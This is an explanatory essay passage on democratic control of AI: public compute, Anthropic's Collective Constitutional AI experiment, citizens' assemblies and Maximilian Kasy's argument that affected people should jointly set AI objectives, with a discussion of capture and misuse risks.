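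A publicly controlled model can still have rules that the public didn't write. Apertus's developers drew up a "Swiss AI Charter" for contested questions, based on values such as neutrality and consensus. Swiss voters can eventually influence the budgets of the institutes that built Apertus, but they didn't vote on the charter. Owning the supercomputer used to train Apertus also gave Switzerland no control over the assistants most Swiss people use.

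Governments also lend computing power, which helps people who couldn't otherwise afford to train or test models. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot has done this for academic researchers since 2024. Somebody has to decide who gets access, and a committee that favoured established universities would reproduce some of the concentration the scheme was meant to reduce.

### Asking the public to write the rules

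Anthropic's 2023 experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project came closer to letting the public decide how a model behaves. The organisers chose participants to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. It groups people who vote alike, so the organisers can find statements that opposing groups both support. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

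The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, combined similar ones and turned those with broad support into rules. They then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the paper on the experiment, reported that the two were equally helpful and about equally good at language and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. The two models had similar political leanings.

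So public rules didn't make the model worse, and they may have made it somewhat fairer. But Anthropic still decided which of those rules Claude would follow. The participants also voted alone and mostly on general statements. Almost everyone can agree that an AI should be impartial, but a shopping agent can't decide from that whether to spend $15 of its user's money on longer battery life.

A citizens' assembly gives people time to work through such choices. Organisers pick members by lottery, as courts pick jurors, and usually adjust the draw so the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts and interested parties, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations.

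Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 shows what such a body can achieve. A polling company recruited 99 citizens, who spent five weekends on the country's abortion ban and recommended a much more liberal law. Parliament wasn't obliged to act, but it called a referendum in May 2018, and 66 percent voted to lift the ban. The assembly's view was close to the public's. However, in early 2018 the organisers had to remove seven replacement members after discovering that a recruiter had found them through personal contacts instead of by lottery.

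In 2024, 60 Belgian residents chosen by lot met over three weekends and gave their government recommendations on Europe's approach to AI. No developer had to change a model as a result. An assembly like this can influence future laws by advising a government, but if it advises a company, its influence depends on the company's goodwill.

### Kasy's case for democratic control

The economist Maximilian Kasy wants people affected by AI to have more than an advisory role. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (Kasy, 2026) starts from the definition of AI as a system that maximises some measurable objective. People want different things, so Kasy thinks conflicts over the objective are more important than failures to reach it, which most public debate is about. For example, a social network that maximises the time people spend on it may be working as its owner intended.

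The owner gets to choose the objective by controlling what Kasy calls the means of prediction, which are data, computing power, expertise and energy. Kasy uses a formula from Google DeepMind researchers to explain why so few organisations control enough of these. In its standard form, a language model's prediction error is

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^0.34 + *B* ÷ *D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, *E* is the error that no model can avoid, and *A* and *B* are constants. To halve the part of the error that depends on the model's size, a developer needs 2^(1 ÷ 0.34), or about 7.7, times as many parameters. To halve the part that depends on data, it needs about 12 times as much text. Improvement is predictable but increasingly expensive, so companies raced to raise money, and universities dropped out.

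Kasy argues that giving people ownership of their data wouldn't solve this, because AI learns patterns that apply to everyone. Suppose patients share medical records with an insurer under a method called differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that nobody can tell whether any one person's record is included. Each patient can share safely, but the insurer still learns which visible traits predict a disease and can then refuse cover to everyone who has those traits, including people who shared nothing. Similarly, a shopper who keeps her data private may still pay a higher price if other people's purchases show that shoppers like her will accept it.

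Kasy concludes that individual rights and markets can't settle these conflicts, and that the people affected should decide together. A vote every four years isn't enough for this. One option is an assembly chosen by lot that meets regularly and makes decisions. Another is liquid democracy, in which everyone can vote on each question or pass their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on again.

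The argument about data is convincing, but controlling the inputs gives less control over the objective than Kasy suggests. Musk controlled Grok's data and computing power but could only roughly control its political slant. In the ACES mock shop, nobody seems to have chosen the agents' preference for certain positions on the page. Shoppers and most sellers would presumably agree that this was a defect, so testing would help more than a vote.

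A public body also doesn't need to own data centres to set an objective. A law could bar commissions from influencing an agent's recommendations while the developer kept its chips and models. Competition can settle some disagreements without a collective decision. If one shopper wants the lowest price and another wants the fewest returns, they can use different agents or give the same agent different instructions. Kasy's case is stronger for effects that people can't escape by switching agents, such as prices based on other people's data.

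### Capture, delay and misuse

Lobbyists would find an assembly harder to capture than a permanent regulator in one respect, because assembly members serve briefly and don't need donations or a later job in the industry. But whoever writes the question and invites the experts has a lot of influence. A developer would know far more than the members about what its model could do. The developer could claim that a change it disliked was technically impossible, and the members would need independent engineers to check the claim.

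Deciding who counts as affected is also a problem. Shoppers, shops and publishers have conflicting interests in an agent's rankings. If sellers who depend on agents make up 1 percent of the population, a purely random assembly of 100 people has a 37 percent chance of including none of them (0.99 to the power of 100). Reserving seats for sellers would fix that, but it would also guarantee an organised industry a place.

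Liquid democracy has a different weakness, which is that a few well-known people can collect many votes, as happened in the online system used by Germany's Pirate Party. Kling and colleagues (2015) found that these "super-voters" seldom used their full power and mostly sided with the majority. But a party of volunteers is an easier test than decisions that could be worth billions of dollars to a company.

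A citizens' assembly would be too slow to approve every update to an AI system. In Ireland, about a year and a half passed between the assembly's first meeting on abortion and the referendum, while a developer can change a system prompt in minutes. An assembly could instead set lasting principles, such as when an agent must ask its user before spending more, and a regulator could test each new version against them.

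Political misuse is the most serious risk, and it grows with the public body's power. Governments would fund Kasy's institutions and enforce their decisions. A government that could assign computing power could withhold it from a developer that refused to help with surveillance, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests that some officials would be tempted to do so. Politicians might then use a badly designed assembly to present a decision they had already made as democratic.

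Austin argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. Selecting an assembly's members at random helps make it representative. Transparency and accountability would need published evidence and reasons, and courts that could overturn decisions outside the assembly's powers. An assembly might begin with one narrow subject, such as the default assumptions of shopping agents. Developers could be required to adopt its recommendations or explain publicly why they hadn't, and a regulator could fine them for false explanations. This would give the public a limited say without giving the government control of data centres.
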